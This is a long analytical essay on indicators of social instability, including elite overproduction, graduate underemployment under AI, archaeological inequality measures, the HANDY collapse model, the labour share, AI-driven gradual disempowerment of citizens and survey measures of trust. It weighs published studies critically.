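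The reasoning is mostly that elites are better able to organise. A hungry farm labourer may have a stronger grievance than an unemployed lawyer, but the lawyer can draft a manifesto and raise money, and probably knows somebody at a newspaper. Turchin also argued in his Bloomberg article *Blame Rich, Overeducated Elites as Our Society Frays* (2013) that as more people compete within the elite, they gradually stop cooperating, and the political class splits into hostile ideological camps. Some of the losers become what he calls counter-elites, who recruit followers among people with falling living standards. This is one way to justify multiplying the scores in the stress index, since leaders can't succeed without followers, who often need leaders too.

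Some recent unrest fits Huntington's version fairly well. Lichtenberg (2026), in *42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don’t need*, describes Nepal in September 2025, where youth unemployment was about 21% and people were already furious at politicians' children for showing off their wealth online. When the government banned 26 social media platforms, protesters set fire to public buildings and the prime minister resigned. At least 76 people died. In India, a protest movement formed in 2026 after the chief justice compared some unemployed young people to cockroaches. It mainly targeted leaked national exams, including the medical entrance exam, and the education minister resigned in July. But Lichtenberg chose countries where people had protested. Showing that blocked ambition caused the unrest would also require looking at countries where graduates are just as frustrated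 but don't protest.

### Counting elites

No statistical office publishes the number of surplus elites, so researchers use proxies.

Top incomes are the most common measure of elite overproduction, but the top 1% is always 1% of the population, so it can get richer without getting larger. A widening income gap does mean that the reward for joining the elite has grown, which should lead more people to compete for a place. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, finds that American wage inequality rose substantially from 1980 to around 2015 and has narrowed modestly since.

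Turchin avoids the problem by counting households above a fixed level of wealth. The number of American households worth at least $10 million in constant dollars grew about tenfold between 1983 and 2019. Part of that increase comes from ordinary economic growth, which pushes households over the threshold even if nobody's rank changes. The count matters more where the number of positions is fixed, as with the 100 seats in the Senate. *End Times* treats competition for political office as concrete evidence of a surplus of elites.

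A more direct measure compares the number of people with credentials to the number of posts. In the Bloomberg article, Turchin noted that the number of American lawyers tripled to 1.2 million between the mid-1970s and 2011, while the population grew by 45%. Mounk reports that advertised tenure-track jobs in history roughly kept pace with the number of new PhDs until the 2008 recession, then fell steeply. However, the gap was about as bad in the 1970s as it is now.

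The most quoted proxy for elite overproduction is graduate underemployment, as measured by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Recent graduates, defined as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, count as underemployed if their job typically doesn't require a degree.

| Proxy | American record | Is there a growing surplus? |
|---|---|---|
| Wage inequality | Up from 1980 to about 2015, slightly down since | Yes, then easing |
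| Households worth $10 million or more | About tenfold growth, 1983 to 2019 | Yes, a very large one |
| Lawyers | Tripled from the mid-1970s to 2011 | Yes |
| History PhDs per advertised post | Bad in the 1970s, better until 2008, bad since | Only since 2008 |
| Recent graduates in non-graduate jobs | Around 40% for decades | Hardly |
| Recent graduates' unemployment compared with all workers' | Usually lower until 2018, higher every month since January 2021 | Yes, but recently |

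The proxies also give different dates for when American stress began to rise, which is a problem for a theory that puts the start at about 1980. A researcher who chooses the proxy after seeing the unrest can find support for almost any starting date.

The same proxy can also show different trends in different countries. Among British graduates who work outside London, the share in non-graduate jobs has risen from 31% in 1993 to 42%, according to *AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education* (Hillman and Kirchschlaeger, 2026). By the same measure, the surplus of graduates in the United States has stayed roughly constant.

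### The case against an American surplus

This looseness is Mounk's first complaint. He accepts Huntington's theory for fast-developing countries but rejects Turchin's extension of it to rich ones. He quotes the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who reviewed *End Times* for the New York Times. Fukuyama thought Turchin could find elite overproduction in so many eras because he defined "elite" so flexibly. The word sometimes meant the top 1% of incomes, sometimes the top 10%, and sometimes any professional with a degree.

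Turchin's partial answer is that elites have ranks. He told *Fortune* in 2025 that too many lower-ranking elites mean fewer benefits for all of them, giving crowded airport lounges as an example. The definition of an elite can also reasonably vary between societies, since Confucian scholars had no equivalent in Tudor England, but changing it within one country and period is harder to defend. When the historian Bret Devereaux criticised his work in passing, Turchin replied that he had tested the theory mainly on the United States since 1789, especially recent decades. That addresses the objection that he works only on ancient empires, but not Fukuyama's, because a flexible definition can fit American history as easily as Roman.

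Mounk then distinguishes two readings of the theory. On the broad one, elites are people with high incomes or wealth, and America is unstable because too many people expected prosperity and were disappointed. He replies that most graduates did become prosperous. When he wrote, the median household income was $80,610 overall, $117,600 for Americans with a bachelor's degree, and $172,100 for those with a professional degree. Only about 5% of recent graduates were unemployed, while youth unemployment in China was around 20%. Recent graduates were also no more likely to be underemployed than graduates three decades earlier.

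The comparison with China is weaker than it looks. Mounk endorses Tocqueville's reasoning that people rebel when they get less than they had come to expect, and an American graduate's expectations have little to do with China. The point about underemployment is much stronger because it concerns whether graduates get the kind of job they trained for, and it still holds in 2026.

One study found that 52% of new graduates are underemployed and that 45% still are ten years later. Wildavsky (2026), in *The Misplaced Panic Over "Underemployed" College Graduates*, points out that the study left out everyone who went on to a further degree, about 38% of all graduates. If none of those who did were underemployed, the ten-year figure for all graduates would be about 28%.

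Unemployment data now count against Mounk's argument. Lichtenberg reports that recent graduates were more likely to be unemployed than the average worker in only eight months between 1990 and 2018. By June 2026 their unemployment rate was 5.7%, against 4.1% for all workers. Graduates are still less likely to be unemployed than non-graduates of the same age, but the gap has narrowed. Some of that narrowing is a statistical effect. Waldron's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* shows that the share of young non-graduates who were in the labour force fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2025, against 0.8 for young graduates. People who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate makes non-graduates' prospects look better than they are.

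On the narrow reading, elites hold positions that are scarce by nature, such as elected offices, professorships and leading roles in films. Mounk agrees that too many people want these positions but thinks those who miss out do fine. A failed novelist in America can become an advertising executive or an assistant dean, whereas a Korean law graduate in the 1960s might have ended up in unskilled factory work. AI could weaken this argument more than any of his others, because the second choices are mostly office jobs. Until recently, students who wanted a safe career were usually told to study computing, but it already looks less safe. In the 2024 data that Lichtenberg cites, computer engineering graduates had 7.8% unemployment, the second-highest rate of any subject, while special education teachers had 0.7%.

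Mounk also says that scarce glamorous jobs are nothing new, and this objection is hard to answer. Mintz recalls that the economist Allan Cartter warned in 1976 of far too many doctorates. A supporter of Turchin could reply that the years around 1970 were violent too, but the academic job market was fairly good for decades afterward, while Turchin's index was rising.

His last objection is that the larger political change came from Donald Trump's movement, not from the frustrated academics who may have led Occupy Wall Street. The movement's leaders have little in common with an unemployed historian, and its new voters were mostly working class. This weakens the case for using graduate underemployment as a proxy more than it weakens the theory, which expects the followers to be struggling workers and allows the leaders to come from business or politics. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2023)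 carried a related objection, that many graduates side with the establishment. White voters with degrees leaned Republican for decades but favoured Democrats by 52% to 47% in 2022. Disappointed graduates may well defend institutions they still hope to join, especially against a movement they dislike.

Mounk also found an apparent contradiction in Turchin's nineteenth-century data. Turchin's index of political stress for the north-eastern states reached its minimum around 1830, but Mounk says recorded riots and similar events in four northern states peaked between about 1825 and 1835 and then declined.

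### AI and young graduates in 2026

The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates* notes that the New York Fed's underemployment rate has hovered around 40% for decades. Some newspapers treated the June 2026 rate of about 42% as a sign of upheaval to come, but the rate was higher in October 2020, at 43.4%. It was 40.6% in the third quarter of 2024, and 42.5% both at the end of 2025 and in the third quarter of 2026. If AI caused the whole increase since 2024, it would account for about two of those 42 points.

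Unemployment among recent college graduates has moved more. It rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, then eased to 5.2% in the third quarter, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) from the news site FingerLakes1.com.

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing young workers' employment comes from Stanford. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, which handles payroll for millions of Americans. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and followed each age group separately. After generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, even allowing for problems that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations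 held steady or grew, as one would expect if AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience.

Other studies make it hard to extend that result to graduates in general. Bertolami (2026), in *What Happened To The So-Called AI Job Apocalypse?*, reports that a policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute found no large-scale job destruction from AI so far. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, reports that studies from Denmark and Australia find little evidence that AI is causing weak entry-level hiring.

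Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They chose those months because graduate unemployment is especially high in summer and 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Using the government's monthly household survey, they found the same result whether they compared recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates, or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

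These results can all be true. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and some of the people software firms turned away may have found other work. Fairlie and Wu measured unemployment, so their results don't show graduates who wanted to be programmers but now serve coffee, even though such graduates matter a great deal to a theory about disappointed ambition.

Several other causes could explain the weak market. Unemployment among young graduates rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025. According to the newsletter The Daily Upside, New York Fed researchers attribute 64% of that rise, or about 0.4 percentage points, to remote work, which makes novices harder to train. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment in 2026 and jobs that people can do remotely. *Class of 2026*, by the labour think tank EPI, attributes the weak market to low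 hiring across all industries and notes that the information sector employs only 2.3% of young graduates. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, dates the loss of the graduates' advantage to early 2019, before ChatGPT or the pandemic.

Many graduates blame AI anyway, according to *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026). This matters for the theory because political movements depend on what people believe has happened to them. A campaign against AI companies could recruit unemployed graduates even if slow hiring was the real cause of their unemployment.

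AI could also raise the underemployment rate even if every graduate stays in the same job. The New York Fed decides which jobs need a degree partly by using a Labor Department survey on the education each occupation requires. If AI let people without degrees work as insurance analysts, and the survey answers changed accordingly, every analyst with a degree would count as underemployed, including the well-paid ones. Until 2023, the New York Fed published separate figures for graduates in good non-college jobs and in low-wage jobs, which would have helped show whether a rise in the rate reflected graduates moving into worse jobs.

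### How AI could enlarge or shrink the surplus

AI could worsen the shortage of professional jobs for people already in training but ease it for those who come after them. Suppose that 140,000 people a year qualify for 100,000 professional openings, so 40,000 miss out. AI then cuts the openings to 80,000, and 60,000 miss out. School-leavers choose other careers, but students already in training keep graduating at the old rate for another five years, by which time an extra 100,000 people have missed out. If the number qualifying then drops to 100,000 a year, only 20,000 miss out, half as many as before AI. Even so, it would take five more years for the total who have missed out to fall back to what it would have been without AI. Many of the extra 100,000 would spend their twenties disappointed, and Turchin considers people of that age the most open to radical politics.

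Demand for degrees may already be weakening. Wildavsky cites a Gallup poll from October 2026 in which a record-low 31% of Americans called a college education very important. Turchin opposes restricting access to university, according to the summary of a *Le Monde* article in *Work on Elite Dynamics and Inequality*, a page on his website. Fewer degrees would not necessarily mean fewer aspirants, because people without a diploma can also want power or wealth.

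Cheaper expertise would change the value of a degree. The economist David Autor argues, in an essay that MIT summarises, that AI could let middle-skilled workers take on medical, legal and programming tasks now reserved for highly educated people. He says this depends on investment in workers and is not a forecast. The early experiments are encouraging. Among more than 5,000 customer-support agents, Leigh reports, AI raised productivity by 15% overall and by about 30% for the less experienced and less skilled. In a randomised experiment, using AI shrank the difference in productivity between people with more and less education by about three-quarters. A nurse who could safely do more of a doctor's work would gain pay and standing, but a newly qualified doctor with large debts might see the change as a broken promise. Popular distress could therefore fall while elite competition rose.

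Milanović and Gilman (2026) ask in *The End Of Upward Mobility* who is protected if professional work loses its value. They describe a class they call "homoploutic", made up of people in the top tenth by wages, by income from capital and by total income. About 3% of Americans belong to this class, compared with less than 1% of Mexicans, and the American share has grown since the early 1980s. Its members receive about $20,500 a person each year from capital, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. Milanović and Gilman write that these people can rely on their salaries in a bad year for the markets and on their investments if they lose their jobs. A young lawyer with debts and no investments has no such protection, so AI could stop people from rising without displacing many who are already at the top.

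Their essay also links the growth of this class to falling mobility between generations, but the evidence on that is mixed. *Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality* (Wodtke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that overall class mobility stayed largely stable for Americans born between 1945 and 1990, falling in the upper and lower classes and rising in the middle. According to a University of Chicago summary, the shift towards professional jobs has slowed, so less upward mobility comes from growth in these jobs and more movement comes from competition for existing places. This is arguably better evidence for elite overproduction than a fall in mobility would be, since it means more people are competing for positions whose number is growing more slowly.

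In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanović describes a threat from the very rich. He imagines a few extraordinarily rich owners of technology and a large group of people, perhaps 15% or 20% of the labour force, whom AI has made unemployable. One of the owners might lead the discontented against the others, much as rival politicians did at the end of the Roman Republic. This could happen without underemployed graduates, so a researcher watching only the graduate statistics would miss it. Milanović offers the scenario as a sketch and calls the effects of AI difficult or even impossible to predict.

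AI may also open new routes to wealth and status. The software engineer swyx, in *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*, expects tiny teams working with AI coding agents to become very rich, and argues that AI makes it easier to change class, even as inequality grows. Burgess (2026), in *Young people should be optimistic about AI*, reports that *The Economist* estimated in September 2026 that AI had created about a million American jobs and destroyed about 200,000. But many of the new jobs are in skilled trades, so the total is weak evidence about elite positions.

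Those routes might close again if AI became good enough to found and run companies by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* relays an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that nobody could then rise by working or starting a business. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return, so the richest families would stay the richest. Politics might be one of the few ways left to get ahead, which would make the contest for office much fiercer. Alternatively, people raised in such a world might never expect to rise, and by Tocqueville's reasoning they would have less cause to rebel.

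## Inequality and concentrated power

Inequality appears in most accounts of why societies fail, but the word can refer to differences in income, wealth or power, which don't always rise and fall together. Income is what people receive each year, and wealth is what they own. Power is concentrated when a few people can make decisions for everyone else and nobody can easily stop them. A newly qualified surgeon may have a high income and no wealth, while an official in a one-party state can have a modest salary and the power to jail people.

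Inequality could weaken a society in several ways. Poor people may resent the rich and support a rebellion. Rich people may capture the state by using money to shape laws and win office, so that the government stops fixing problems that don't affect the rich. Both groups may also become less willing to share costs. For example, if a town needs a sea wall, rich families on the hill have little reason to pay for it, and poor families by the shore may refuse to pay while the rich avoid their taxes.

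Modern data give these ideas some support. *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality* (Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman, 2025) cites research on two dozen democracies over 25 years that links high economic inequality to polarisation, distrust of institutions and weaker democratic norms. These are signs of political strain, but democracies can last a long time under such strain.

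### Kemp's Goliaths

Luke Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* that inequality has undermined states for five thousand years. He calls these states Goliaths because, like the giant in the Bible, they look strong but have hidden weaknesses. Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* describes three "Goliath fuels" that Kemp thinks let a ruling group dominate everyone else: resources that are easy to steal and store, such as grain; weapons that a few people can monopolise, such as bronze swords; and land that people can't easily leave. In Kemp's account, once a hierarchy exists, people near the top compete for status and take more and more from those below. When a drought or rebellion eventually comes, the rulers handle it badly because they are preoccupied with keeping power.

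Kemp compiled the Mortality of States index, a list of about 300 states, and also used Seshat, a database that scores past societies on features such as size and hierarchy. By his account, signs of rising inequality came before decline in almost every case. One of his examples is Çatalhöyük, a town founded about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. For about a thousand years, its people lived in mud-brick houses of similar size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then house sizes diverged. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to nearly 1 (one household has everything), doubled in three centuries. People abandoned the town within a few more centuries.

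Kemp also argues that ordinary people often gained from collapse. Wismayer writes that by the end of the western Roman Empire, people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and that Mediterranean people began to grow taller again only after Rome declined. If Kemp is right, an indicator could correctly predict the fall of a state without predicting much suffering.

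A review in *Peace Magazine* calls the book a "grand narrative" and notes that Kemp knows 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. Like Turchin's list of crises, his list of fallen states can't show how often inequality rose without a collapse. Kemp also counts several things as signs of inequality, including feasting pots, rich graves and monuments, so he has several chances to find one that increased. A huge new temple might reflect oppression, prosperity or both.

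### Measuring inequality from houses

House sizes offer a fairer test because archaeologists can measure them in places whether or not those places lasted. They calculate the Gini coefficient of the floor areas of a settlement's homes, including storage. A hamlet with four houses of 50 square metres and one of 200 has a coefficient of 0.30. The database that Kohler and colleagues describe covers about 53,000 residential buildings in some 4,000 settlements.

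Houses also vary with climate, building materials and custom, but these are mostly the same for neighbours, so researchers compare houses within one place and period. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* makes the same point about families who kept animals indoors, since their neighbours usually did too. Where written records survive, the inequality estimates based on them agree reasonably well with those based on houses. On the Greek island of Delos, inscriptions suggest a wealth Gini of 0.51 and houses give 0.54. For the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, Spanish colonial documents suggest an income Gini of 0.8 and houses give 0.75.

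House sizes probably understate wealth inequality, since a family can own far more than its house suggests. They are a poor measure where many people rent, because a large tenement adds to the landlord's wealth rather than the tenants'. Graves can also give different results from houses. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* found this in central Europe, although neither measure showed a clear change over the whole period.

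*Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* (Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) compared these Ginis with how long people occupied each site. More unequal settlements lasted slightly longer, and the pattern was stronger in larger and more hierarchical settlement systems. Lawrence and colleagues don't think inequality itself helped settlements last. Large centres had more varied occupations and could take food and taxes from smaller places in hard times, which would make them both more durable and more unequal. A high Gini was also a very weak predictor of how soon people would leave.

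This counts against a simple rule that unequal places fall sooner, but it doesn't quite test Kemp's theory, because a city can outlive its state, as Rome did. Kemp is also mainly concerned with rising inequality, whereas all but 23 of Lawrence and colleagues' sites had only a single snapshot of their houses.

Another study in the same collection, which Kohler and colleagues summarise, did follow inequality over time and found a pattern closer to Kemp's. It examined Britain, the Maya region, and the Bronze Age societies between the Mediterranean and South Asia. Each first grew economically without becoming more unequal, then went through periods of extraction and rising inequality. In two of the three, productivity and inequality eventually both fell. But three regions are too few to show that inequality caused the decline.

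The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest fit both views. In *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*, Kohler, Bird and colleagues (2023) found that differences in wealth persisted from the late 800s to the late 1200s, after which people left large parts of the region. But the more unequal settlements tended to last longer.

Concentrated power may be a better warning sign than unequal housing. Lawrence and colleagues cite research finding that longer-lived cities in pre-Hispanic Mesoamerica tended to have more collective government. They also list large, long-lived cities with low Gini coefficients, including Athens, Mohenjo-daro and Teotihuacan. Kemp describes Teotihuacan as a city where an oligarchy regained power before the city burned, though the two accounts could be describing different centuries.

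### The HANDY model

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, built a mathematical model in which inequality can destroy a society even when nature is plentiful. They started from equations that ecologists use for wolves and rabbits, with people as the wolves and nature as the rabbits. They then divided the people into commoners (*C*) and elites (*E*), and added a store of wealth (*W*) alongside nature (*N*):

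d*C*/d*t* = (*b*₁ − *m*₁)*C*

d*E*/d*t* = (*b*₂ − *m*₂)*E*

d*N*/d*t* = *γN*(*λ* − *N*) − *δCN*

d*W*/d*t* = *δCN* − *r*(*sC* + *κsE*)

In the first two equations, each class grows when its birth rate *b* exceeds its death rate *m*. In the third, nature regrows towards a ceiling *λ* at a speed set by *γ*, while each commoner depletes it at a rate set by *δ*. Elites extract nothing, and everything the commoners extract goes into the store of wealth. Full pay is a subsistence wage *s* for each commoner and *κ* times as much for each elite. When the store runs low, everyone receives only a fraction *r* of full pay.

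Hunger then raises the death rate. In the standard version, births each year equal 3% of each class's population, while deaths rise from 1% with enough food to 7% with none. Because elites start with so much more, they don't go hungry until *r* falls below 1/*κ*.

| Use of nature per worker | Elites' pay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No elites | Population rises smoothly and stays stable |
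| 2.5 times optimal | No elites | Population overshoots, then settles at a lower level |
| 4 times optimal | No elites | Repeated collapse and recovery |
| 5.5 times optimal | No elites | Permanent collapse |
| Optimal | 100 times commoners' | Commoners starve, then elites; nature recovers |
| 15 times optimal | 100 times commoners' | Permanent collapse of people and nature |

"Optimal" here means the rate of use that supports the largest stable population. In the fifth case, the society looks healthy for about 500 years before it collapses. Motesharrei and colleagues suggest that elites in such a society could point to its long success as a reason to change nothing.

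The delay comes mostly from the starting numbers, because the model begins with one thousandth of an elite person. Growing at 2% a year, the elite reaches about 20 people after 500 years, in a society of about 75,000. By year 700, it would have about 1,000 members, who at full pay would together consume as much as 105,000 commoners do.

The collapse also follows almost directly from the assumptions. The commoner population stops growing when commoners' pay falls to two-thirds of subsistence. At that point, elites, who are paid 100 times as much, are still well fed, so their numbers keep growing by 2% a year. If the two classes have the same birth rate, their populations can't reach a stable balance at any level of inequality. Elite families in the model never lose their status, commoners never rebel, and nobody can change *κ*.

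Motesharrei and colleagues found that some unequal societies survive in their model. In one, elites receive ten times as much as commoners, and the birth rates are 2% for elites and 6.5% for commoners. This society is sustainable only in the sense that its population stays constant. The equations imply that its commoners live on a twelfth of a subsistence wage and that 6.5% of them die every year.

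Nobody calibrated the model by measuring a real society, so it can show that a collapse is possible under certain assumptions, but not how likely one is. To judge the likelihood, researchers would need to estimate birth rates, resource use and inequality for many societies, and check whether the model distinguishes those that collapsed from those that survived. Motesharrei and colleagues offer it as a tool for "thought experiments". They compare its collapses to those of the Maya and Easter Island, but a resemblance is weak evidence, especially as archaeologists dispute what happened in both places. They also note that the Roman, Han, Assyrian and Mauryan empires dominated their neighbours militarily for centuries. All four were highly unequal, so such societies can last a long time.

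### AI, wages and the labour share

No official statistic measures *κ*, but it is related to the labour share, the percentage of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital as profits, rent and interest (Axios, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). The American labour share stayed around 63% in the late twentieth century, began a long decline in the early 2000s, and has now fallen to 52.8%. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this is the lowest share since records began in 1947.

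Economists disagree about whether AI is responsible for the fall. Some quoted by S&P Global (2026) think it is, because companies are spending heavily on data centres and the returns go mainly to shareholders. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the fall mostly came before the AI boom.

The timing supports Daco's view. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the New York Fed, found that only 1.6 percentage points of the decline had come since the pandemic. The recent fall also looks much like earlier ones, in that it happened within industries, with little or no contribution from a shift towards industries that spend less on labour. AI could still have had some effect, since it could also lower the labour share within industries.

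AI could reduce the labour share while raising wages. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% but wages by only 0.35%, so labour's share of output falls from 53% to about 52.5%. In the stress index, the same gap would appear as a lower relative wage. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) distinguishes workers whom AI can replace from those it complements, and finds that the replaceable workers' wages fall during the transition. In its model, the pay gap between the two groups doesn't depend on how many people are in each, so retraining would help the people who switched but wouldn't narrow the gap.

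*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) used a language model to make decisions for simulated Chinese workers. After five rounds of AI shocks, average pay rose from 247,000 to 379,000 yuan in the top tenth and from 47,000 to 50,000 in the bottom tenth, raising the ratio between them from 5.3 to 7.6. Because the workers are simulated and the shocks are assumed, this is much weaker evidence than payroll data.

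AI seems to narrow the productivity gap between workers in some jobs. In the customer-support study that Leigh reports, productivity rose about twice as much for novices as for the average agent. The pay gap may or may not narrow too. A call centre could narrow it by raising novices' wages or by no longer paying extra for experience. The second option would send the savings to shareholders, so pay could become more equal within a job while labour's share of income fell.

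A falling labour share makes wealth more unequal if the owners of capital are already rich, though widespread ownership through pension funds would weaken that effect. The labour share can also obscure inequality among workers, because a highly paid AI researcher's salary and a cleaner's wages both count towards it. Incomes may also diverge between countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that AI could affect growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

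### States that no longer need their citizens

Kemp fears that AI will also concentrate power directly. According to Wismayer, Kemp counts data among today's lootable resources, autonomous drones among the weapons a few people can monopolise, and mass surveillance among the barriers to leaving a territory. He sees a "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithmic systems crush democracy, as one plausible future.

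*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar outcome could arise without a tyrant or a sudden takeover by machines. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, run the economy, and serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. States that wanted educated workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect citizens even more than elections do.

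AI could gradually weaken the public's influence over government. If AI systems came to produce most of a country's output, most tax revenue would come from AI companies, and the government would lose little of it if the public became less educated or less healthy. If software and drones did most of the policing, the government would depend less on human officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, but the government could ignore voters with fewer consequences.

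Sharing out the profits from AI would not fully solve the problem of concentrated power. If the government paid everyone an income from AI, people could live comfortably, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem from the economy to politics.

Many indicators of resilience would look excellent in such a country. Crime might fall, tax revenue might rise, and public services might improve. Protests could become rare because the police could use AI to predict and stop them. Their rarity would then no longer be evidence that people broadly accept their government, as it can be in a country with free assembly. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, separately from labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. Neither measure has a track record yet.

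### Oil states and other replies

The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which depend more on income from a resource such as oil than on taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax participate less in politics, while rulers can use the oil money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them, and it calls for a tax on AI use before other governments lose that incentive too. The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their citizens have few political rights, but their governments have long spent oil money on public jobs and services, and both monarchies have lasted for generations. A ruler who doesn't need taxes may still spend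 money to keep people content, so the Gulf states are better evidence for a loss of political voice than for poverty or collapse.

It is also unclear how much of that loss oil caused. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Its example suggests that countries that already have strong elections and courts could keep them even if AI came to supply much of their revenue.

The comparison with oil states may understate the danger in another way, because those states still need human soldiers and officials, whereas AI could replace many of them. Governments also usually control their oil, but private companies own most advanced AI, so a government that stopped depending on its citizens might come to depend on a few firms instead.

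Retired people are a partial counterexample to the argument. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But they live among workers who support pensions because they expect to retire themselves, and nobody has seen how a democracy treats its people when hardly anyone works.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different assumption. Accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. But AI development depends on electricity, chip factories and investors' confidence. If AI weakened the institutions that keep these going, progress could stall while governments still needed their citizens' work.

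## Trust in institutions and in other people

A government that still depends on its citizens needs their cooperation most in an emergency. Surveys of trust are the usual way to estimate whether citizens would cooperate. Institutional trust is the share of people who say they trust government, courts, media or other institutions. Interpersonal trust is the share who say most other people can be trusted.

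Indicators of trust in institutions and in other people measure belief. *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, defines trust as a belief that a person or institution will behave as well as one expects. Trustworthiness is whether they actually do. People can trust too little, as when depositors panic and ruin a sound bank, or too much, which helps swindlers.

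### How trust helps in a shock

Trust reduces the need for enforcement, which is slow and expensive. Suppose a flood contaminates a city's water and officials ask its million residents to boil it. If 90% believe the warning and comply, officials have to reach the other 100,000, but if only 60% do, they have to reach 400,000, probably with the same staff.

Interpersonal trust affects behaviour through what people expect of each other. People have more reason to stay at home during an epidemic if they expect their neighbours to do the same, because staying in is a burden and achieves little if nobody else on the street does it. Distrust can lead people to hoard in a similar way. A driver who expects others to hoard petrol has a good reason to fill the tank first, and that expectation alone can start a shortage.

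A government that few people trust can sometimes work through people they do trust. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) describes how Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams during the West African Ebola epidemic to visit households every day and find the sick. In Sierra Leone, local liaison teams made people more willing to accept vaccine trials. A national poll about trust in the government would not have measured trust in these local leaders and teams.

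### When distrust is useful

Trust in an untrustworthy institution can make a society more fragile. In 2004, more than half of Greeks said they tended to trust their government. Greek governments were understating their budget deficits at the time, so much of that trust was misplaced, and more suspicious voters might have exposed the problem sooner. In 2012, during a depression that shrank Greece's GDP by a quarter, only 7% said they tended to trust the government.

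Since then the government has become more trustworthy in some measurable ways. The OECD reports that Greece ran budget surpluses in 2024 and 2025, processes new pensions much faster than before, and now ranks among the countries with the strongest anti-corruption strategies. Yet in the polls up to 2023, trust never got back above 37%. If higher trust were counted as higher resilience, Greece would have been rated more resilient in 2004 than in 2023.

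Distrust can also be a reasonable response to news. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that the share of Americans who trusted the government in Washington fell from 77% in 1964 to 36% in 1974. During that decade, Americans learned that officials had misled them about the Vietnam War and that the president had helped cover up the Watergate burglary. The OECD argues that such declines in trust give democratic institutions a reason to improve.

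Distrust protects people only if it is selective. Someone who disbelieves every official can't tell a justified evacuation order from a foolish one, and is as easy to harm as someone who believes every official.

### What the surveys ask

Bell's figures come from a question that American pollsters have asked since 1958 and that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, still asks. The polling company Gallup reports its yearly American survey in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* and reviews its World Poll in *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026). Edelman (2026), a public relations firm, surveys people online in 28 countries. The World Values Survey, an academic project, is the best-known source on trust in other people. It and the European Values Study have combined their latest complete rounds into one dataset, which the European Values Study describes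 in *New dataset versions*.

| Survey | What counts as trust | Who answers | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Bell | Trusting Washington to do right "just about always" or "most of the time" | US adults | 17% (September 2025) |
| Gallup, US | "A great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence, averaged over 14 institutions | US adults | 27% (June 2026) |
| Gallup, World Poll | Confidence in the national government | Adults in 136 countries | Median of 50% (2025) |
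| OECD | 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, for the national government | Adults in 33 countries, mostly online | 40% (late 2025) |
| Edelman | The top four of nine points, averaged over business, government, media and NGOs | 33,938 people online | 57% (late 2025) |
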